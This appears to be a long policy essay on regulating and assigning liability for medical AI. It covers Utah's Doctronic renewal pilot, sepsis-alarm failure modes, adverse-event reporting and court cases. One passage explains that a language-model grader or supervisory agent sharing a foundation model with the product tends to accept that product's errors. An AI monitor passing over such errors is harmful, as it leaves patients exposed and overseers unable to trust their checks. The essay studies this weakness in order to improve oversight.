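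Utah normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed professionals, but a 2024 law lets the state's AI office temporarily waive rules for companies that test AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice for these renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on them, as long as the clinician relied on the AI and did not deal directly with the patient. Such a prescription can therefore carry a doctor's name even if no doctor assessed the patient.

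The agreement waives no federal law and preserves a harmed patient's right to sue. It does not mention malpractice insurance. The AI office later objected to Doctronic's terms of service in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The terms said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals.

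Human review would shrink in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

This resembles the supervised practice in the licensing proposals, but the samples are small. If each patient had one renewal, an AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 29% chance of reaching phase three without seriously harming anyone.

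Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. The company's own scientists wrote the study, and nobody independent had reviewed it. It also tested diagnosis, whereas a renewal system has to judge whether an existing treatment is still safe. Bressman said in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the program began.

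Utah has since published some results from its AI prescription renewal pilot. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

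At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and neither doctor would support about 22 of them. The sampling in phase three would catch only one or two of those 22, after the pharmacy had received the prescription. Most of the 22 might do no harm. About three months into the pilot, the AI office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that the disagreements up to then posed risks ranging from none to minor-to-moderate.

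The figures may still overstate the AI's performance. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each case on information that the AI had collected. If the AI never asked about a new stomach ulcer and the patient didn't mention one, renewing a blood thinner would look reasonable to both the AI and the doctors. The state also didn't report how often two doctors agree about renewals, so it is hard to say whether 91% is good.

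The state's medical licensing board learned of the program only after it had started. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter on April 20 asking the state to suspend the program immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The board only advises the department, so it could not stop the pilot. Public Citizen, a consumer group, backed the call for suspension, while the American College of Physicians (2026) urged strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

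Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI licensing, attributes such resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping this work, but some of their objections were sound. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to particular drugs on the list, the AI office consulted clinical experts and proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed regular visits to a physician and screening questions about bleeding before each refill.

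The AI office has a reasonable argument for continuing. Conventional renewals are often hasty too, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need, and the office cites an estimate that links failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. But it concedes that a patient's full medical history matters most in chronic illness, the pilot's main target. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, without requiring either.

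The FDA could settle part of the dispute by deciding whether the product is a device. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. That view is hard to reconcile with the FDA's approach, because the exemption for decision-support software covers only advice to professionals and automatic renewals would fall at the autonomous end of the agency's grid. Renewing an allergy pill would rank low for harm, and renewing a blood thinner much higher. The executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. The agency has indicated that it will limit its involvement, and a spokesperson said only that it had not authorized any AI chatbots.

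In July 2026 the pilot was still in phase one, and Doctronic expected to begin fully automated renewals soon. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October. It allowed one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether Utah granted it. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Bergman would prefer that states leave clinical competence testing to a federal body and concentrate on supervision and enforcement, so that developers could not pick the state with the easiest exam.

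## Which failures each check can catch

A licensing exam, a hospital survey and a nurse at the bedside would catch different failures, because each relies on different evidence. The table groups the sepsis alarm's possible failures by where they arise.

| Failure | Example | Who could see it | When | With what data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the model | Scores are too low for patients over 80 at every hospital | The developer and the FDA | Before sale | Test results from many hospitals, split by age |
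| Mismatch with a site | The alarm works at a large teaching hospital but gives mostly false alerts at a small one | The hospital | In a silent trial or the first months of use | The hospital's own scores and diagnoses |
| Faulty integration | Laboratory results reach the alarm in the wrong units | The hospital's IT staff, sometimes the supplier | At installation, and after changes to connected software | A comparison of the alarm's inputs with the patient record |
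| Misuse or over-trust | A doctor sends a sick patient home because the score is low | Colleagues at the time, or the hospital afterwards | At the bedside or in a later review | What the user saw and decided, and what happened to the patient |
| Rare harm | An unusual combination of drugs masks the signs that the model relies on | Whoever pools reports from many hospitals | After many thousands of uses | Reports of harm and the total number of uses |

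Device review is best placed to catch flaws in the model, which affect every copy. But reviewers mostly see whether the software gives the right answer, and seldom whether patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde searched public sources, so these counts leave out any unpublished studies that developers gave the FDA.

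The checks are most likely to miss integration failures. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two reports of a remote patient-monitoring platform failing to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed. Neither testing the model's accuracy nor testing the staff would reveal such a failure. Someone has to send a test alert through the hospital's own system and see whether it arrives.

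Some failures fit more than one row. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum gives an example in its guide to coding adverse events (IMDRF, 2026). Software that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays misses it in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. The investigation finds that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and that the problem began with version 2.3, an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. This is a flaw in the model, but it would also be a mismatch between the software and the patients at a hospital that treats many people like this one. A hospital with few such patients might never encounter it.

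### An alarm that passes centrally and fails locally

Suppose the sepsis alarm catches 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those without it (its specificity). If *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, the share of alerts that are right is 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). The result depends heavily on the hospital:

| Per 1,000 patients | Where 10% have sepsis | Where 2% have sepsis |
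|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |

The model is equally accurate at both hospitals by the measures a developer would normally report, so a central reviewer could reasonably pass it. But nurses at the second hospital would have to check about seven patients to find one with sepsis, and might conclude that the alarm is useless. Whether they'd be right depends on how long each check takes and how many of the 16 patients they would have spotted anyway.

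The second hospital could have predicted this from its own sepsis rate and the published sensitivity and specificity, without testing anything. That calculation is probably the easiest institutional check. But it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across hospitals, and the results for Epic's model suggest they may not.

If a small hospital counts how many of its alerts are right, it can discover quite quickly that an alarm wastes its nurses' time. After 1,000 patients, it would have 114 alerts, and the 95% margin of error on the share that are right would be about 6 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between 14% and 47%. Its 20 sepsis cases would be too few to show how many the alarm misses. To count the misses, it would also have to look for sepsis among patients who never triggered an alert.

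Nurses would notice the false alerts before anyone had done a study, but the developer and the FDA might not hear about them. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that doctors find unhelpful and ignore. Nobody reports it, because people don't ordinarily think of uselessness as a reportable fault.

### A harm too rare for one hospital

Suppose the alarm seriously harms one patient in every 10,000 monitored hospital stays. A hospital with 2,000 such stays a year should expect 0.2 of these harms a year. Its chance of having none in a year is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or 82%, and its chance of having none in five years is 37%. A trial of 2,000 patients before sale would also have an 82% chance of showing none.

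Together, 500 such hospitals would have a million uses and about 100 harms a year. About 80 of the hospitals would see exactly one harm, which they could easily put down to chance, and only about nine would see two or more. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires about 30,000 uses, which would take one hospital 15 years and all 500 together about 11 days.

Pooling is therefore the only practical way to detect such a harm, but it works only if staff recognize the harm, connect it to the alarm and report it. A death from sepsis that the alarm missed looks much like any other death from sepsis. If hospitals reported one case in ten, the 100 harms would produce ten reports, and to judge whether ten was a lot, an analyst would need to know that they came from a million uses.

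### How well pooling works

American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that would likely cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, while individual clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. Until this year, the reports went into a public FDA database called MAUDE.

Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports about them. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers also state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, which seems inconsistent with their own table, where the four largest product types make up 82%. By either figure, most of the devices had few reports or none. The makers of the two products with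 the most reports may just be more diligent about reporting, so those products may not be especially dangerous.

Many of the reports lacked the details that matter most for AI:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

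These reports don't give a location, so nobody can tell whether ten failures came from ten hospitals or from one with a faulty connection. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so it can't provide a rate of harm.

The labels can also mislead. Both reports classed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and each either described the death as unrelated to the device or contained no sign that the device was involved. In another case, a hospital patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that analyzes heart scans. The patient later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its analysts rather than to the software, but the database lists the event as an injury from an AI device.

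A more basic difficulty is that some AI failures are patterns across many patients rather than single events. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. No individual report could show this error, because an 80% chance allows for some patients to be healthy. Individual reports also can't reveal drift or higher error rates in one ethnic group. To detect these failures, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients, which is a different job from collecting complaints.

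Few of the reports come from the people who see patients. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* attributes about 0.5% of American device reports to health facilities and about 0.7% to voluntary reporters. Manufacturers file most of the rest, so the reports depend largely on what companies hear from their customers. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, which covers medical devices generally, estimates that 45% of health professionals have encountered an adverse event involving a device but only 17% have ever reported one. The surveys behind these averages varied widely. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* lists reasons for not reporting, including uncertainty about what counts as an adverse event, fear of blame, and doubt that reporting achieves anything.

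A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, a lower share than earlier research had found for other devices. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and colleagues) gives some reason to suspect that the failures are harder to notice. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching entry in either MAUDE or a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries, though the study matched entries by device and manufacturer name and may have missed some. But half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, so the reports that do exist are informative.

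### Newer reporting schemes

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to move MAUDE's device reports into it by the end of May. The agency had been handling about six million reports a year in seven databases. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, which should help analysts notice clusters sooner. The announcement doesn't mention requiring reporters to supply any new information about AI.

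International reporting codes have changed more to suit AI. IMDRF's scheme now has one code for finding a problem with an AI's training or validation and another for concluding that such a problem caused the event. In the pneumonia example, though, the code for the problem itself is "False Negative Result", which doesn't mention AI. The AI codes apply only once an investigation has traced the cause, so they will do little to catch failures that nobody investigates.

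Vague reports remain common for devices in general. In data from openFDA (2026), the agency's public data service, the code for insufficient information appeared 17,327 times between June and October 2026, and the code for having no suitable term appeared 13,293 times. The code for a computer software problem appeared 10,231 times.

Pooling data across countries is harder still. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices contained AI, some were closed to the public, and a product could have different names in different countries. The European Union plans to require manufacturers to report to a shared database, but that part of the database was not yet running. The researchers compared their searches to driving in severe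 fog, where they could see enough to avoid a truck but not smaller objects.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every quarter any significant changes to their training data and to the conditions in which people use the device. For the sepsis alarm, hospitals could add monthly counts of uses, alerts and confirmed sepsis cases. Poor performance would show up in these counts even if no one recognized an individual failure, but rare harms would still need individual reports.

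### When three checks work like one

No single check catches everything, but several together can catch more. Suppose device review catches 80% of faults, the hospital's check 60% and the user 50%. If the checks miss faults independently of one another, then out of 100 faults, 20 would get past device review, eight of those would get past the hospital, and four would reach patients (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04).

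This multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that each check is as likely to catch a fault that the previous one missed as any other fault. If the hospital only reads the developer's test report, and the user's training only repeats the same results, neither will find anything that the reviewer missed. The share of faults that reach patients will then stay near 20%, even with three checks.

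Separate organizations can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Epic built its original sepsis model on billing codes, so a hospital that used those codes to evaluate the model would have repeated the developer's error on its own patients. Some faults are also hard to find. If the hospital caught only 20% of the faults the reviewer missed, and the user caught 10% of the rest, about 14 of the original 100 would reach patients, even if everyone worked honestly and separately.

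*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) warns that a language model used as a grader tends to favour answers from the same model, and that any error in the grader carries over into the assessment. All three worked at the FDA, which asks in a later discussion paper, as quoted by Innolitics, whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring after sale. These agents could review far more cases than clinicians can. But if an agent uses the same foundation model as the product, it is more likely to accept the product's mistakes as correct.

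One way to measure how independent the checks are is to plant known faults and record which checks miss each one. The researchers in Pakistan planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, but they tested only the physicians. A fuller test might present the same 50 faults to the sepsis alarm's reviewer, the hospital and the nurses. If all three missed the same ten, adding a fourth check of the same kind would waste money.

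### Whether another check always helps

Adding even a weak check does no harm if everyone else keeps working as hard as before, but it can let more faults through if others rely on it and become less careful. Suppose the FDA relies on hospitals to catch what it misses, and its own catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. If the hospital still catches 60% of the remainder, the two together miss 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The FDA alone would have missed the same share at its old standard, so any further fall in its catch rate would leave patients worse off than with one careful check.

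American policy already makes trades of this kind, for example by exempting decision-support software and relying on clinicians' own checks. According to FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the agency published a notice in September 2026 on exempting some radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from the 510(k) process. Users can also become less careful, as when the mammogram readers in Nottingham missed more cancers on images that the AI had left unmarked. It is harder to know whether hospitals test a product less carefully because it has FDA clearance, but they have a reason to, since less testing saves time and money.

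Extra checks also block some good products. If each of three independent checks wrongly rejects 5% of safe and useful systems, together they reject about 14%. Rejecting a sepsis alarm that saves lives harms patients as well as the developer.

It can still make sense to relax one check when another is strengthened. The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, and Innolitics makes a reasonable case for this. A study before sale covers one version of a device and one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. But monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it, and the public reporting system doesn't yet show how often most AI devices are used, let alone how often they fail.

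Accepting monitoring after release in place of testing beforehand makes more sense for some failures than for others. No affordable trial would find a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses, so the FDA loses little by leaving it to monitoring, provided that someone counts the uses and collects the reports. But a promise to monitor later is a poor substitute for testing if a model scores everyone over 80 too low, because the developer could find that flaw in existing records before any patient depended on the alarm.

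## Who answers when something goes wrong

Suppose a patient over 80 dies of sepsis after the hospital's AI warning system gave no alert. The developer had trained the model on too few people of that age. The hospital had raised the alert threshold to spare its nurses false alarms. The nurse, who had six other patients, took the lack of an alert as reassurance, and the doctor did not come until morning. Each of them can truthfully say that the patient might have lived if someone else had acted differently.

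The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. Blaming whoever is formally in charge may punish someone who knew nothing, and blaming the whole organization tends to excuse everyone in it. Thompson preferred to hold officials responsible for an outcome if their own acts or omissions helped cause it, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was not their fault. By that test the nurse has a fair excuse, since nobody had mentioned the problem with patients over 80 and the hospital decided how many patients each nurse had. The developer, however, could have found the problem in its own data.

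When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the person closest to it, even if they had little power to prevent the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish compared that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height suddenly had to take over. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

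The choice of assurance target determines who must produce evidence before anyone uses the system, but state courts mostly decide who pays if something goes wrong. The choice can still affect who gets blamed. A nurse certified in catching the alarm's mistakes will look more at fault for missing one, even if nobody could have caught it.

### Whom a patient can sue

| Defendant | Usual claim | What the patient must show | Difficulty with AI |
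|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or nurse | Malpractice | Care fell below what a competent colleague would have given, and this caused the harm | Few settled standards for when to follow or overrule software |
| Hospital | Liability for its employees, or negligent credentialing | An employee was negligent, or the hospital gave privileges to a doctor it should have known was not competent | Credentialing law is about people, not software |
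| Developer | Product liability | A defective design or inadequate warning caused the harm | Unclear whether software is a "product", and hard to prove what is wrong inside a model |

A patient can sue all of them at once, and in many states the jury then assigns each a percentage of the fault. So the law can already divide responsibility among several parties, at least for damages.

The claim against the developer is the least predictable. *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, a guide from the doctors' network Sermo, says this claim depends on the state and on how the court classifies the software. Its example is Raine v. OpenAI, a suit alleging that ChatGPT's output contributed to a user's death. No doctor was involved, so the argument is about the product.

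When a doctor is involved, the developer can often rely on the learned-intermediary rule. Under this rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients of risks by warning their doctor, who knows the patient and can decide what the warning means for them. The rule makes sense if the doctor can use the warning. A doctor who reads "Scores run low in patients over 80" knows to look harder at an 85-year-old, but can't act on "Results may be inaccurate", which a court could reasonably find inadequate.

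### Why approval can block a claim that clearance does not

In 1976, Congress barred states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A verdict for an injured patient can count as such a requirement, because it implies that the manufacturer should have designed or labelled the device differently. Whether the law blocks such a verdict depends on which FDA review process the device went through.

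In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a failed pacemaker wire. The FDA had cleared the device through the 510(k) route, which set no specific safety requirements for it. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery after the doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. That catheter had premarket approval, so the manufacturer could not change the design or label in ways that affected safety without going back to the agency. The Court therefore barred the patient's state-law claims. Patients can still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking FDA rules, but those claims are narrower and harder to prove.

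One of the Court's reasons in Riegel was that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. This is a weakness of jury trials, but the ruling leaves an injured patient with no one to sue if the doctor acted reasonably in trusting an approved device.

Very few AI devices have premarket approval, so few have this protection so far. Putting the whole burden of proof on the device could change that. Stricter review before sale would probably prevent some injuries, but it could also take away the main legal claim of patients who are injured anyway. Congress could avoid this by changing the 1976 provision for AI devices.

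### A robot, a hospital and a surgeon

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), a Washington Supreme Court case, involved a manufacturer, a hospital and a user who had each done part of the checking. Harrison Medical Center had bought a da Vinci robot, which a surgeon controls remotely to operate through small incisions. Its manufacturer, Intuitive, required surgeons to perform two supervised operations before using the robot alone. Hospitals could require more. Tacoma General required three and Swedish Medical Center four, but Harrison let surgeons operate alone after two. Experts testified that surgeons become confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 procedures.

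The surgeon, Scott Bildsten, had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery and two with the robot. In September 2008, Fred Taylor became the first patient he operated on with the robot unsupervised. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index under 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head-down. Taylor had an index of 39 and three such operations behind him. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not use the steep tilt. Taylor suffered a torn rectum, and afterwards he was incontinent and could not walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

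The surgeon, a partner, their practice and the hospital all settled, so only Intuitive went to trial. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. The appeal concerned whether it also had to warn the hospital.

The court held that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, Harrison. Washington's product liability law requires adequate warnings "with the product", and Harrison had bought the product. Intuitive argued that warning the surgeon was enough under the learned-intermediary rule. The majority replied that a doctor passes warnings from the manufacturer to patients, not to the hospital. Harrison decided which surgeons could use the robot, and it needed to know the risks to set sensible rules. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do.

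The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial in which Intuitive would face strict liability for inadequate warnings, so the plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness. But because Bildsten had ignored specific warnings, the court also allowed the trial judge to tell jurors that his negligence might be a "superseding cause", which would end Intuitive's liability.

Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, Harrison, but dissented. In Madsen's view, Taylor's widow could not sue over a warning owed to Harrison, especially after settling with Harrison. Yeary (2017), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, called the decision "bizarre" and said it had no precedent. The decision binds only Washington's courts.

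The state's hospital association sided with Intuitive. The ruling gives hospitals more information, but a hospital that receives a warning also has to act on it. The association argued that the doctor, not the hospital, is best placed to choose the procedure. The majority accepted this but answered that hospitals still have their own duty to make sure their doctors are competent.

If other courts applied the same reasoning to the sepsis alarm, a developer that knew about the low scores in patients over 80 would have to tell the hospital, not just add a line to the doctors' user manual, because the hospital sets the alert level. The FDA had only cleared the da Vinci robot, and the court did not discuss in its opinion whether federal law blocked the claim. If the robot had gone through premarket approval, a new state duty to warn hospitals might well have counted as an extra requirement.

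### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how the public assigns blame when AI is involved. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, more than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and was being sued. One case involved bleeding in the brain and the other an abnormality in the chest, which turned out to be lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist was liable. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives some of the figures more exactly. These are the results for the brain bleed:

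| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found the bleed, and participants learned that half of its positive results are false | 49% |

The gap between the first two rows is small enough to be chance, but the rise to 73% is too large for that. The cancer case showed a similar rise, from 63.5% when the AI missed the cancer to 78.7% when the AI found it. Real jurors hear experts and argue with one another, so the exact percentages may not apply in a courtroom.

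An earlier experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, had a similar result. Participants judged a doctor who had chosen a chemotherapy dose. They were more lenient when the doctor had accepted an AI's advice, especially if the advice was to give standard care, and even if the advice was wrong and harmed the patient.

Together, these results give doctors a reason to go along with the software. At the small hospital in the earlier example, only 14% of the sepsis alerts were right. A doctor who overrules every alert there will be correct about six times out of seven, but only the patients who did have sepsis are likely to sue. Prescribing antibiotics to every flagged patient is legally safer for the doctor but worse for most of the patients. A credential that teaches clinicians to question AI would work against this pressure.

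Telling jurors the AI's error rate could help staff defend themselves, since jurors who knew that half of its positive results were false were much more forgiving. But someone must first have measured that rate. A developer's average could mislead a jury about this hospital, where most alerts are false, so local validation would help protect staff in court as well as patients.

The order of work may also affect whether people blame the radiologist. In a follow-up with 282 participants, the same team compared a radiologist who looked at a brain scan only after the AI had flagged it with one who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State reported that participants were less likely to blame the radiologist who read the scan twice. But reading every scan twice takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy the software. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet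 knows whether a double reading would protect the radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

### Contracts

Hospitals and developers can also agree in advance who will pay. A contract may disclaim any promise that the software is accurate, cap what the developer owes, or require the hospital to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues (an indemnity). The patient, who hasn't signed the contract, can normally still sue the hospital or the developer, but the contract determines which of them ends up paying.

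"Hold harmless" clauses are older than today's AI. Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in JAMA in 2009 that sellers of health record software used them to avoid liability even when their products contributed to an injury. The sellers argued that they did not practise medicine and that clinicians should catch the software's errors. This argument stretches the learned-intermediary rule from warnings to faults. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) found the same problem with AI and urged hospitals to negotiate better terms while developers were still competing for customers. In Utah, Doctronic tried to exclude malpractice liability altogether in its terms, until the state objected. Most contracts between hospitals and developers are confidential, so it is hard to say how common the harshest clauses are.

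Suppose a hospital and a developer are each half to blame for a sepsis death, and the patient's family receives $2 million. If the contract caps the developer's share at one year's fees of $150,000, the hospital pays $1.85 million. The developer then has little financial reason to prevent the next such death, apart from protecting its reputation and avoiding FDA action.

Some of these clauses are defensible. A developer with 500 customers can't foresee how each will use its product, and a hospital that accepts more risk may get a lower price. A large health system can weigh that trade-off and buy insurance, but a rural hospital with no lawyer who knows AI probably signs what it is sent, including promises to pay for errors it has no way to find.

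### What hospitals and developers want

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some came from the provider groups that, as Vaidya reported, want developers held responsible. The American Hospital Association filed its comments on October 19 (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

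The American Hospital Association had explained its reasoning ten months earlier, in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). It argued that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell", because hospitals often cannot see inside a model to find its flaws. The association asked for standards that would set performance measures for vendors, define when poor results must trigger a closer look, and require vendors to keep users informed. It also pointed out that many rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI at all.

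In the same letter, the association asked the FDA not to apply these standards to exempt decision-support software, arguing that clinicians review its recommendations independently. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter, because if hospitals can't see the flaws in a model, a doctor with ten minutes per patient can't either. On the practical side, the association worried that heavy requirements would delay these tools, some of which hospitals use for only a few months. That may be true, but without the standards the doctor would be the only safeguard.

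A federal rule against discrimination by algorithms covers clinicians as well as hospitals and insurers that receive federal money, but it generally does not cover a company that only sells the software. Law360 quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, overstating the burden on doctors when he complained about the rule in 2024 that "you, solely the clinician, are liable now."

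Developers reply that they do not control how their products are used. Intuitive could write a warning about heavy patients but could not stop Bildsten from operating on one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a related argument in its October comments, asking the FDA to take account of any qualified person who reviews the output before it affects a patient. CTA, a technology trade group, has observed that few established protocols exist for who should monitor generative AI once it is in use, and warned the FDA against burdensome mandates. MedTech Dive found the same split in an earlier round of comments, in which medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting and device companies opposed new requirements.

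The reply is correct but incomplete, because developers control more of the use than it suggests. They choose the alert's wording and default level, and they can block use on patients the software wasn't intended for. For example, they could build a sepsis alarm for adults that reads the patient's age from the record and doesn't score children. A developer that could have built in such a limit but only put a warning in the manual has a weaker excuse.

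### Duty and the power to prevent harm

Bressman and colleagues' licensing proposal includes a sliding scale for liability. According to Penn LDI's summary, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when an AI has a restricted licence or performs higher-risk functions. Liability would move to the developer when the AI works more independently, for example on lower-risk functions.

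The scale works well at its ends. If software renews a prescription for an allergy pill with no human involved, only the developer could have prevented a mistake. If it displays a sepsis score to a doctor who then spends half an hour with the patient, the doctor had ample opportunity to disagree. The scale works less well in the middle, where a doctor approves antibiotic orders that the AI has prepared. The doctor is formally supervising, but a doctor who has 60 orders to approve in an hour has one minute for each and is there mainly to take the blame. Developers would also have a reason to keep that doctor in the process, because they would be liable otherwise.

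A better rule would depend on what people could have done to prevent the failure. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, who may not be the party closest to the failure. Suppose laboratory results reach the sepsis alarm in the wrong units at some hospitals. Testing the connection at 500 hospitals for $2,000 each would cost $1 million, while the developer could add a check that rejects impossible values for $50,000. Although the fault occurs at the hospitals, the developer can prevent most of it for a twentieth of the price. The hospitals would still need to test for wrong values that look plausible.

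When either party could have prevented a harm alone, splitting the damages evenly can discourage both from doing so. Suppose a safeguard costs $60,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of expected harm. If the developer and the hospital each pay half of any damages, each saves only $50,000 by installing it, so neither does. A party liable for the full $100,000 would install it, which is the best argument for naming one target in advance.

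Making one party liable for everything doesn't work when both have to act. A sepsis alarm helps patients only if it detects the illness and hospital staff respond. If the developer paid for every sepsis death on the ward, the hospital would lose some of its reason to hire nurses. The developer should therefore be responsible for the alarm's accuracy and the hospital for the response, with a court working out afterwards which of them failed. That is slow and expensive, but if only one party were liable, the other's part of the work would go undone.

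Sometimes the party that can act lacks the information it needs. The hospital can switch the alarm off, but only the developer may know that other customers have reported missed cases. The Taylor decision suggests that the developer should have a duty to tell whoever can act. Once the hospital knows, it can no longer plead ignorance if it leaves the alarm on.

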